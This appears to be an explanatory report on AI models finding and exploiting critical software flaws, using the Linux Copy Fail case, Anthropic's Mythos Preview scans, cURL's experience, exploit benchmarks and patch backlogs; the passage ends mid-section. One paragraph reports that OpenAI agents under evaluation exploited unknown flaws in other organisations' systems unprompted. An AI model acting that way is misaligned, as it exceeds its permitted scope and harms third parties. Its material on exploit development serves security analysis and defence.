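# AI systems that find critical software flaws at scale: consequences for security and the economy, and the policy responses

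## Software flaws, how they are repaired, and the argument in outline

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids, such as reading other people's files or taking over the machine. All large programs contain mistakes, and some of these are vulnerabilities. Until recently, only a few specialists could find the serious ones in well-tested software, and it often took them weeks. Since early 2026, general-purpose AI systems have found such flaws faster and more cheaply in the operating systems, web browsers and code libraries that most other software relies on. Some of the people who build these systems think this endangers public safety, national security and the wider economy. Their argument depends largely on what happens to a flaw after someone finds it.

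### The life of one flaw

Linux is a free operating system whose core, the kernel, sits between a computer's hardware and its programs. In 2017 its developers made a mistake when they changed part of the kernel's encryption code to make it run faster. According to a UCLA security notice, *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), anyone with an ordinary account on an affected machine could exploit the mistake to take complete control of the machine.

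A mistake can also sit in a program for years before it becomes a vulnerability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe one that entered the video library FFmpeg in 2003 and became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it.

The Linux mistake went unreported for nine years. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, then found it with Xint Code, the firm's AI tool for analysing source code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher*. Theori, which named the flaw Copy Fail, says the search took about an hour of scanning, according to TechRadar's *"Copy Fail" flaw impacts all Linux kernels released since 2017*.

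Lee reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026 without announcing it publicly. Telling the maker first and the public later is called coordinated disclosure, and the AI developer Anthropic gives 90 days as the industry's usual waiting period. The recipient then has to triage the report, which means checking whether the flaw is real, how severe it is and how urgently it needs repair. In open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, this job falls to maintainers, who look after the program and are often volunteers. Triage can be most of the work. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool cURL, says in KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes*, an NPR report from April 2026, that fixing a problem is usually quick once his team has agreed that there is one.

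The kernel developers had a patch, a change that removes the vulnerability, on 1 April. It undid the 2017 speed-up. Until then Copy Fail was a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no patch exists. (Usage varies. Anthropic means any flaw that the software's developers did not know about, while some researchers reserve the word for flaws that attackers are already using when the public learns of them. Counts of "zero-days" from different sources often do not compare.)

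A patch protects only those who install it. Most organisations use Linux through a distribution such as Ubuntu or Red Hat Enterprise Linux, whose publisher must first build the patch into its own version. Customers then have to install the update and often restart the machine. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told operators in *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026) to check that the new kernel was actually in use. The time between when a patch is published and when users install it is called the patch gap. Sometimes users have no update to install. According to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026), both distributions still lacked fixes in October 2026 for a different Linux flaw, which Anthropic said it had already used to take control of servers.

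On 29 April, Theori made Copy Fail public together with a working exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. Theori released the exploit so that defenders could test their systems, but attackers could use it too. UCLA noted reports of attacks the next day, and on 1 May the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. On 5 May, NHS England, which runs the public health service in England, judged further exploitation highly likely (*Active Exploitation of Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*, 2026).

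### What a CVE records

A week before the disclosure, Copy Fail received the number CVE-2026-31431. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, an international list of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, and each entry is called a CVE. The numbers let a hospital, a software maker and a government agency be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), authorised organisations assign CVE numbers, and many of them are software makers numbering flaws in their own products. The maker normally has the first chance to assign a number. If a flaw is already public and the maker declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the flaw is real and can have another organisation number it. An organisation typically reserves a number when it accepts a report and publishes the entry later,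 usually along with a fix. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds details, including a severity score out of 10, which was 7.8 for Copy Fail.

Two of the rules affect how to read statistics based on the list. Products made vulnerable by the same shared code get one number, so a single entry can cover one obscure plugin or most of the world's Linux servers. An issuer must also withdraw a number if nobody ever publishes the flaw, so the list counts only published flaws, and a company may know of thousands more.

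*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) counts 176,384 CVEs between January 2024 and October 2026. Attackers are known to have exploited about 1% of them within two or three months of publication. The true share may be higher, because the catalogues behind this figure record when an attack became public knowledge, and some attacks never do.

### Flaw, exploit, attack, harm

Three more things must happen before the discovery of a flaw leads to an attack or a loss, and any of them may not happen. Public debate often overlooks this and treats the discovery itself as an attack or a loss.

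To use a flaw, an attacker must first turn it into an exploit. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told NPR that finding bugs is one step and "building the weapon" another, and that the leading public models would refuse to help with the second. A model that does not refuse can still fail. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report that their model found many Linux kernel flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them that way, because the kernel's other defences held. It did combine flaws so that a person who already had an account could take over the machine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's capacity to turn flaws into exploits and join these into complete attacks.

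Someone then has to use the exploit against a real target. Copy Fail works only for an attacker who already has access to the system, through a legitimate account or some other flaw. In CyberScoop's article *'Copy Fail' is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop*, a researcher at the security firm Rapid7 described this requirement as a large limiting factor.

The attack also has to do damage. CISA's listing established that attackers had exploited Copy Fail, but researchers could not tell CyberScoop how many organisations had been affected. An intruder on a test server may take only an afternoon to deal with, but one on a hospital's records system could do far more harm, and neither the severity score nor the listing distinguishes between the two cases.

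Attackers can do harm without finding a new flaw. Carlini and colleagues note that a large fraction of the harm comes from flaws that already have patches, on machines whose owners have not installed them. A patch also helps attackers by showing them where the mistake was. Daniel Blackford of the security firm Proofpoint told NPR that the average computer user should worry much more about giving away a password.

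### Why a few components sit under most services

Programmers rarely write everything from scratch. Reusing a tested library takes less work than writing a new one, and open-source code is free to copy, so over the decades a fairly small number of components have ended up in a very large number of products. The Linux kernel runs Android phones and all of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, according to the NPR report. Stenberg's cURL moves data in cars and medical devices. FFmpeg handles video for nearly every major service that offers video, and cloud companies depend on another layer of software to keep customers' programs separate. Commercial products contain much of the same open-source code, often where the buyer can't see it.

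One mistake can affect many kinds of organization. The Canadian alert on Copy Fail covers Red Hat, Rocky, AlmaLinux, Oracle, Debian, Ubuntu and SUSE systems, which banks, universities and government departments all run. Not every user is equally exposed, though. UCLA singled out machines used by many people or customers at once, because an ordinary account is easy to get on them. The shared kernel also makes repair easier, since one patch can serve all these systems, while separate programs would each have needed their own.

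### The warning of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model, and said that it would not release it to the public. It offered access only to a group of large technology firms and other organisations that look after critical software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company claimed that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and warned that the effects "for economies, public safety, and national security" could be severe. The figures were Anthropic's own, about a product it intended to sell, and outsiders could check few of them at the time because over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet and their details were secret. Officials still took the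 warning seriously. Mosk records that the chair of the US Federal Reserve spoke to the heads of the largest banks about the model, and that the Governor of the Bank of England said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open."

### The argument in five premises

Anthropic did not set out its reasoning as a formal argument. Step by step, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI finds and proves critical flaws cheaply and in quantity.
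2. Discovery runs ahead of repair.
3. Hostile actors will obtain the ability before defenders have finished the repairs.
4. Attackers therefore gain, at least for a time.
5. Essential services, states and firms share the exposed software, so the harm spreads.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, but the consequences differ depending on which one is wrong. If the third is wrong, defenders have more time. If only the fifth is wrong, attackers still gain the advantage, but the damage stays scattered.

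The first premise depends largely on the word "proves", because a model that demonstrates each flaw has done part of the triage, while one that only writes plausible reports has mostly created work for maintainers. The premise would fail if independent checks showed that most reports were false, trivial or repeats of known flaws. It would also fail if the total cost per serious flaw came close to what skilled researchers cost. Carlini and colleagues put the run that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at under $50. They add that nobody could have picked that run in advance, and that the whole search of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The total should therefore include the whole search, plus the wages of the people who checked the results.

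The second premise depends on how many known flaws remain unrepaired, so a surge of reports does not establish it. AI can raise that number by finding flaws and lower it by helping to repair them. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, describes a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports reaching the open-source projects he works on, but also maintainers who use AI tools to write the fixes. Steady or shrinking backlogs would count against the premise, as would patches that arrive as quickly as before while reports multiply. Such evidence would not fully refute it, because users still have to install the patches, and Mosk notes that his data on software makers' repair times do not show whether users did.

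The third premise concerns whether defenders can repair the flaws that matter before hostile actors acquire a comparable model. Hostile actors might do so through an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control. In April 2026, the NPR report put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. In the same report, Stamos warned that once open-weight models caught up, attackers could use them to write exploits as well as find bugs. The premise would be wrong if defenders finished the repairs before attackers acquired such a model, or if hostile groups had the models but could not do much with them. The risk also depends on rediscovery, the independent finding of the same vulnerability by a second party, because a backlog of secret, unrepaired flaws is dangerous only to the extent that attackers can find the same ones.

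On the fourth premise, Anthropic's own researchers are fairly optimistic about the long run. Carlini and colleagues compare AI models with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Attackers did adopt fuzzers, but fuzzers are now a standard tool of defence. The researchers expect the same of AI, but think attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly. The premise would be wrong if the number of flaws that attackers exploit, especially before a patch exists, did not rise as the capability spread. The share of flaws exploited is a worse measure, because publishing thousands of extra flaws lowers it even if attackers do not change their behaviour.

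Under the fifth premise, attacks on shared software would cause failures that reach many organisations at once or spread from one to the next. This goes beyond an increase in existing cybercrime, which already costs perhaps $500 billion a year by an estimate that Anthropic itself calls uncertain. Many systems can contain the same flawed code without failing together, because differences in configuration, internal barriers and working backups can keep each intrusion local. The premise would be wrong if attacks on shared software grew more common but kept causing separate, recoverable losses. Outage records could test it if they showed how many other services went down with the first, but a count of the organisations that run the flawed code would not be enough.

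## What AI systems can find and exploit

The first premise is that AI finds and proves critical flaws cheaply and in large numbers. Anthropic went further when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, claiming that AI models "can surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic or its partners. Outsiders have also checked AI findings, and the share they accepted as real ranges from about a tenth to nearly all. The share varies partly because models confirm different kinds of flaws in different ways.

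### How a model searches a program

A language model by itself only produces text. To hunt for flaws it needs a scaffold, a program that lets it open files, run commands and see what happens. The scaffold for Mythos Preview was simple, according to Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), which summarises Anthropic's technical account. A search goes roughly like this:

1. The model reads part of the source code, typically a part that handles data from outside.
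2. It forms a hypothesis about a fault, for example that the program trusts a file to be as long as the file's own label claims.
3. It writes a test input and runs the program on it.
4. If the program crashes or a checking tool raises an alarm, the model has its confirmation. Otherwise it revises the hypothesis or drops it.
5. It writes a report with the cause, the location and the test input, so that someone else can repeat the result.

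Memory errors suit this loop well. A program in C or C++ sets aside a block of memory for, say, a picture, and the language does nothing to stop the program from writing past the end of the block and overwriting whatever lies next to it. A skilled attacker can sometimes use that to take over the program. Such mistakes are hard to spot by reading, because the line that reserves the block can be thousands of lines away from the line that overruns it. But they are easy to confirm with a tool named AddressSanitizer, which surrounds each block with a forbidden strip and stops the program when it touches one, so people can check a reported flaw without relying on the model's judgement. Artificial Intelligence Pulse gives this combination as Anthropic's reason for concentrating on memory errors. The company also had the model look for flaws that nobody had reported, since it might have memorised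 known ones from its training data.

A missing permission check is harder to confirm. Suppose a hospital's records system lets any member of staff open any patient's file. Nothing crashes, because the program runs as written. The model can identify this as a flaw only if it has information that the hospital wanted to keep some files private, and the code may not include that information.

UK government teams met this problem when they searched the government's public code with AI models. According to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, one team passed each project through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the previous agent's conclusions. In one case, an agent lowered the severity of a finding after discovering a backup mechanism. A team member still checked every line. The teams found serious flaws that no memory checker would catch. One flaw let a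 stranger run commands on a build server by posting a comment, because the usual protections covered submitted code but not comments.

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Over two weeks, AISI engineers had models search their own cloud systems for incorrect settings, which also don't cause crashes.

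### The scan of a thousand open-source projects

In the largest published test, Anthropic ran its own model, Mythos Preview, on more than 1,000 open-source projects over a few months. By 22 May 2026 the test had produced 23,019 candidate flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's staff, then checked 1,752 of those 6,202 by reproducing each flaw and rating its severity again. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. Nearly a third of the real flaws were therefore less severe than the model had rated them.

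The 90.6% rate comes from only 1,752 of the 23,019 candidates. Those 1,752 were 28% of the candidates that the model rated above medium, and they included none of the 16,817 that it rated medium or low. Anthropic's update does not explain how the firms chose which candidates to check. If they started with the most convincing reports, a smaller share of the rest will be real, and the company's projection of nearly 3,900 serious flaws will be too high. The rate also doesn't measure how many flaws the model missed. The premise that AI systems can find flaws in large numbers still seems to hold, because even if every unchecked candidate were false, 1,094 confirmed serious flaws would remain, which is a lot for one search.

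Anthropic's roughly 50 partners searched their own software as well, and together they reported more than ten thousand high or critical flaws in the first month or so. That total is harder to assess because most of the details are still secret. The internet company Cloudflare reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considers the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

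Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's result is more persuasive than a reviewer's confirmation because developers who have to change the code have a stronger reason to check that a flaw is real.

That comparison is less reliable than the count itself. The two searches covered different versions of the browser, Anthropic does not say how much effort went into each, and Mozilla's engineers had presumably learnt something from the first. However, a first search usually finds the easy flaws, so a second would normally find fewer, which favours the newer model.

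### What happened at cURL

Daniel Stenberg of cURL spent years complaining about worthless AI-written bug reports and eventually closed the project's bug bounty, which had paid people for finding flaws. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that the reports became detailed and mostly accurate around March 2026, while their number kept rising.

In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on 178,000 lines of cURL's code and sent Stenberg the results, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, cURL's security team accepted one, at low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms about behaviour that cURL's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing" and said he saw no evidence that it was significantly better than earlier AI tools.

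The method may explain part of this. In the notes that Stenberg quotes, the model confirmed each candidate by rereading the source code, with no mention of a crash or a memory checker, and the scan found no memory errors. One would also expect the three false alarms from a model that has to guess what the programmers intended. It flagged behaviour that looked wrong but that the developers had documented.

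The scan also came after other AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred fixes in cURL over eight to ten months, probably a dozen or more of them for vulnerabilities. Stenberg points out that each search leaves fewer easy bugs for the next. He objects to the special status given to one model, but he writes that AI tools in general are significantly better than any traditional code analyser at finding security flaws, and that any project that has not used them will probably find a huge number once it does.

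The scan also did not show that little was left to find. The next release of cURL fixed 18 flaws, including one that had been in the code since March 2001. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, a community effort found them after the Mythos scan. If so, the model had missed the 2001 flaw. In October, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced fixes for 22 more, including one that Stenberg rated high severity, the first since 2023.

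In the most recent test of an Anthropic service on cURL, in November 2026, the company's OSS Scanner sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Anthropic does not seem to say which model the service uses. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The last was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about. So 41 reports (91%) described a real fault, but only five (11%) described a vulnerability. The project had recently tightened its criteria for vulnerabilities, which lowered the second figure.

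Only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that the cURL project had confirmed in 2026 were memory errors that would probably have been avoided in a memory-safe language, which prevents such errors automatically. AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports that cURL received in the preceding few months, so models can evidently help people find other kinds of flaw too. Stenberg says that models can detect when code contradicts its own comments or the published rules of a network protocol. In those cases, what the programmers intended is written down, so the model can compare the code with it.

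### How often the findings hold up

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field's research, collects similar figures for other AI systems. The researchers work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and at universities in Grenoble and Maryland, and their paper has not yet been peer reviewed. The table shows some of its figures alongside those from Anthropic and cURL.

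| Search | Who judged the findings | Share accepted | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RepoAudit, a research tool, May 2025 | Maintainers | 94% (bugs of any kind) | Lbath and colleagues |
| XBOW's AI agent, June 2025 | Bug bounty programmes | 72% of 886 closed reports | Lbath and colleagues |
| Aikido Attack, a commercial agent, May 2026 | A security firm | 96% | Lbath and colleagues |
| Mythos Preview on open-source projects, May 2026 | Mostly outside security firms | 90.6% of 1,752 | Anthropic |
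| Mythos Preview on cURL, May 2026 | cURL's security team | 1 of 5 | Stenberg |
| OSS Scanner on cURL, November 2026 | cURL's maintainers | 5 of 45 | Stenberg |

Both low figures come from cURL, a heavily tested program whose maintainers apply strict standards. Maintainers do not always reject what outside firms accept. At wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, Lbath and colleagues put the confirmed share at 97%. Mythos Preview had also found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, since patched, that let an attacker pass off a fake website as a bank's. The percentages also do not measure quite the same thing, because some judges asked only whether a fault existed, while cURL's also asked whether it could plausibly hurt anyone.

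Models tend to overrate the severity of the flaws they report, a problem called severity inflation. Stenberg describes reports that depend on sequences of options that real applications are unlikely to use. He adds that human reporters are also bad at judging severity. Because triage depends on these ratings, an inflated rating may put a minor bug ahead of a dangerous one.

Lbath and colleagues found that, among CVE entries published in 2026, those naming an AI system as the finder were rated high or critical about as often as other entries from the same organisations, so the public record does not suggest that AI finds mostly trivial flaws. They preferred the severity score given by the organisation that issued the entry, so the AI system's own assessment did not determine the rating. The comparison covers only published flaws, and many of the weakest claims would have dropped out before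 publication.

### What a finding costs, and how much the model matters

The clearest published price comes from the UK government's searches. Nine government organisations took part in weekly hackathons over a month, and participants made 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, the units AI companies use to charge customers, or about £32 per finding. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, converts the £13,000 to $17,467.

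The £32 excludes the wages of everyone involved, which for these searches could easily exceed the cost of the tokens. Some of the findings were weaknesses that the departments already understood and had contained by other means, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre does not say how many were new or critical. It does mention critical weaknesses that let outsiders bypass a login, see private data or run their own commands. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

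The cost of finding a serious flaw remains uncertain, even for a search whose total cost was published. It is also uncertain for Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, because the company gave the computing cost but not the cost of the experts who checked the results. The time saved may be easier to establish. Witts (2026), in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats*, reports that a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said models were finding flaws that would once have taken "weeks or months". Because the hackathon teams searched public code, an attacker with access to similar models could have run the same search for a similar sum.

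Some critics argue that smaller or older models find the same flaws, and that the alarm over Mythos Preview was therefore misplaced. The hackathons partly support this. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that the model mattered less than how people used it, and that with a good set-up many models at or near the frontier performed comparably at scanning code. The best results came when human experts divided up the problem and the model worked on narrow tasks within a structured process.

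Anthropic accepts part of this. skybrian-links' *Claude Mythos preview* (2026) quotes the company as reporting that Opus 4.6, which was already on sale, found high and critical flaws "almost everywhere we looked". Anthropic maintains that Mythos Preview finds more flaws, and more severe ones. A good test would give several models the same code, scaffold and budget, then compare the flaws they found. Neither the Firefox figures nor the published hackathon results come from such a test.

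If the critics are right, though, the first premise becomes stronger, because it is about AI systems in general and would then hold for models that far more people can already use. The case for treating one model as uniquely dangerous would be weaker when it comes to finding flaws, but not necessarily when it comes to exploiting them.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

Mythos Preview outperformed Opus 4.6 most at turning flaws into exploits. The Hugging Face forum post *Claude Mythos Preview* relays Anthropic's figures for exploiting flaws in Firefox. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic call the difference a "step-change". Opus 4.6 could therefore send maintainers many reports of real flaws but was nearly useless for attacking the same software.

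Researchers have since built standard tests of this skill. Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model could reproduce a known vulnerability. ExploitBench measures whether it can go on to build a working exploit for V8, the part of Chrome that runs scripts in web pages, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Mythos Preview Surpasses SCONE-bench Results in Smart Contract Exploitation*. ExploitGym is another academic benchmark for exploit development. Anthropic, which had supported the development of both benchmarks, reported that Mythos Preview was the strongest performer on both in May 2026.

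Mythos Preview, the strongest system, built a complete exploit in only 14% of attempts on a benchmark of browser-engine flaws, according to an Anthropic comparison that Lbath and colleagues cite. That may be enough for an attacker who can easily try again. If every attempt had the same independent 14% chance, ten attempts would produce at least one exploit 78% of the time. But some flaws are probably much harder to exploit than others, so repeated attempts at a hard one would help less.

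AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. Models have improved quickly on its tests. In December 2025 AISI reported that a model had that year, for the first time, completed expert-level cyber tasks, which usually require over ten years' experience. It estimated that the length of task a model could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish both of AISI's ranges. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also did well in an AISI evaluation, which Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* takes as a sign that several companies' models may be improving at once.

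The ranges had no active defenders to watch for strange behaviour, shut off compromised machines or change stolen passwords. Completing one shows that a model can plan and carry out a long series of steps against a network that does not respond, but not how it would perform against a bank whose security staff monitor its network around the clock.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in other organisations' systems over days to weeks, without any human telling them to, as Lbath and colleagues recount. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and one of the victims, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, each confirmed the episode independently. It showed that models can exploit new flaws outside a laboratory, but it does not give a success rate because nobody designed it as a test.

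### What outside evidence has established

Lbath and colleagues tried to determine how well supported these findings are. They collected more than 50,000 sources and rated AI systems by how much of a task they completed without human help and by what share of their results held up. An "expert" rating means that a system's results hold up about as often as an expert's would, or roughly nine times in ten where nobody has published a rate for experts. The ratings count only what a system reports, so a cautious system that misses most flaws can score very well.

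On this scale, AI agents were finding and proving real flaws without human help by mid-2025, well before Mythos Preview. They reached expert precision that August. Systems that anyone can sign up for followed around May 2026, and open-weight models followed within months. The highest ratings for these two tasks are based on independent confirmation, except those for open-weight models.

The evidence is weaker that AI systems can find flaws with expert precision in code that specialists had already examined for years. By 7 November 2026 only restricted systems had shown this ability, and the rating rests largely on Anthropic's scan of open-source projects. The 90.6% counts as independent confirmation in the rating because outside firms did most of the checking, but those firms were working with Anthropic, which published the result.

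By that date, no model released since September had reached a higher level at finding or proving flaws. However, the ratings record only when a system first reaches each level, so they would omit a newer model that only equalled an earlier one. They also exclude what an attacker does after proving that a flaw exists, such as breaking into a company's network. The findings therefore support the premise about finding and proving flaws, but provide much less evidence about whether a model can complete an attack.

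Another reason for caution is that Anthropic's own Claude models read and scored most of the evidence, some of which was about Anthropic's products. When two of the authors first scored 16 recent entries themselves, they agreed with Claude's autonomy rating on only 10. They then clarified their rules and had Claude score everything again, after which they agreed on 15 of 16. They also checked every entry they kept against its sources.

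Public vulnerability records provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's rating of a model. Organisations published 89,749 CVE entries between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Every class of vulnerability increased, so memory errors alone cannot explain the rise. Where the age of the faulty code is known, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent between July and October 2026 as in 2025. Lbath and colleagues consider this consistent with AI systems finding flaws that earlier tools had missed.

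It is unclear how much of the increase is due to AI. In 2025, 268 entries named an AI system as the finder. Between January and October 2026, 2,290 did, less than 3% of the total. The true share must be higher because most entries name no tool, but it can't be calculated from the list. The names of the finders are more informative. About 70% of the credits in 2026 went to people who had never received one before, up from 51% in 2025. Until then, that share had fallen every year since 2022.

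## Whether repair can keep pace with discovery

The second premise is that discovery outpaces repair. Whether it holds depends on how many reported flaws remain unrepaired. In Anthropic's scan of open-source projects, that number roughly tripled between May and November 2026. The added danger depends on which flaws remain unrepaired and whether anyone can tell which ones they are.

### Repair as a queue

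In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, Faghani (2026) treats repair as a queue. Valid findings arrive at one rate, a team repairs them at another, and the backlog grows or shrinks by the difference.

Suppose a software company receives 100 valid reports of flaws each week and its staff can repair 60. The backlog grows by 40 a week and reaches 1,040 after six months. If the staff repair flaws in the order they were reported, a flaw reported at that point waits about 17 weeks. If the company then doubles its capacity to 120, the backlog shrinks by only 20 a week and takes a year to clear. If the company had doubled its capacity at the start, no backlog would have formed.

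How much discovery can increase before the backlog grows depends on how much spare capacity the team had. If this company received 20 valid findings a week before AI, discovery could triple to 60 a week before the backlog began to grow. At 100 a week, discovery has risen fivefold, so the backlog is growing.

Faghani also assumes that overload makes triage worse. The load, L, is the number of findings that arrive divided by the number that triage staff can handle. Triage quality, Q, is 1 while L is at most 1. Above that, Q = 1 / (1 + γ(L − 1)), where γ sets how fast quality falls. If the company can triage 60 findings a week and γ is 1, L is 1.67 and Q drops to 0.6. Faghani's formula for exposure divides by Q, so each waiting flaw then adds two-thirds more risk than it would if Q were 1.

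Suppose 100 flaws are found each week, 10 of them dangerous, and a team can repair 60. If the team has perfect triage, it repairs the 10 dangerous flaws first, and its backlog grows by 40 minor flaws a week. If it picks at random from each week's findings, the backlog grows just as fast, but the team repairs only six of the dangerous flaws a week on average, and about 104 are waiting after six months.

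The same backlog of unrepaired flaws is more dangerous when attackers work faster. If attackers need 20 days from discovery to write an exploit and repair takes 30, they have 10 days to use it. If AI halves the time they need, they have 20 days, even though repair still takes 30.

Some of the assumptions are doubtful. In the basic queue, every flaw takes the same effort to repair and urgent ones get no priority. Repair capacity also stays fixed unless someone deliberately raises it, whereas the AI tools that find flaws may help to repair them. Faghani tested the equations on 260 simulated systems with invented parameters and describes the results as qualitative. The results therefore show what happens if flaws arrive faster than they can be repaired, but not whether this happens in any real organisation.

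Whether repair can keep pace also depends on how long the 100 findings a week would last. Discovery reduces the number of hidden flaws, while new code adds more. If programmers stopped adding flaws, searches would eventually find nothing new and even a slow team would catch up. Lbath and colleagues cite conflicting evidence from before AI. One study found no clear depletion in mature software, while another found that flaws in OpenBSD became rarer after years of audits. They see no sign of depletion so far in 2026. The number of CVE entries published each month rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

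### What happened to Anthropic's reports

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, and 75 of those flaws (14%) had patches. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of similar severity.

Anthropic gave three explanations for the small number of patches. It was still early in the 90-day disclosure period, so more patches would follow. Some maintainers had probably patched flaws without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic had to look for those patches itself. Anthropic also acknowledged that its reports were adding to the load on already overworked maintainers. Several said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

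Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Because this average was calculated early, it presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, which were probably the easier ones to fix.

The latest figures cover flaws of every severity, so they should be compared with the May totals for all severities. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, copied those totals, which showed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects and patches for 97 of the flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them. The share with a known patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had risen from 1,499 to 4,458, because over those 23 weeks Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23.

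The November figures also show that lack of time, Anthropic's first explanation, cannot account for most of the shortfall. By then, maintainers had had every flaw reported by 22 May for more than 90 days. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those early reports, 967 of the 1,596 (61%) would still have had no known patch. The calculation isn't exact, partly because some patches are unannounced. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that the company removed many duplicates from its November totals, and the May total may include some of these.

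Some of the 4,458 may not need repair. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without a prior check by an outside firm, and it warns that these may include false positives. Maintainers may also accept that a fault exists but decide it falls outside what their program promises to protect. Lbath and colleagues calculate that maintainers had fixed 25% of the reports a security firm had reviewed and only 5% of those Anthropic sent directly. Checking a report first may make repair more likely, but the two groups also differ in severity and perhaps in age.

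There is also a backlog of flaws waiting to be reported to maintainers. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them. Some of the rest are duplicates or already known. Anthropic says many others are real but that it has not reported them because of limited capacity. Maintainers sometimes patch flaws before Anthropic reports them. The security company VulnCheck found 18 such cases in Anthropic's published ledger.

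Low repair rates for reports sent in bulk are older than AI discovery, as Lbath and colleagues found when they compared several programmes.

| Programme | Period or date | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSS-Fuzz, automated testing built into projects' own workflow | Within 90 days, published 2021 | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, a Google research team | 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
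| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| syzbot, automated testing of the Linux kernel | Within 90 days, 2019 to 2023 | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative | November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, all reports | November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Big Sleep, which uses AI, has one of the highest shares, while syzbot had one of the lowest before AI was finding flaws at scale. So the number of reports and how they arrive may matter more than whether AI found the flaws. Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes also differ in their targets and the severity of their findings. Large vendors, which repair their own code, have broadly kept to their usual repair times.

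The second premise is therefore well supported for open-source projects that receive reports in bulk. AI has put many more projects in the position the Linux kernel's developers were already in.

### The vulnerability database falls behind

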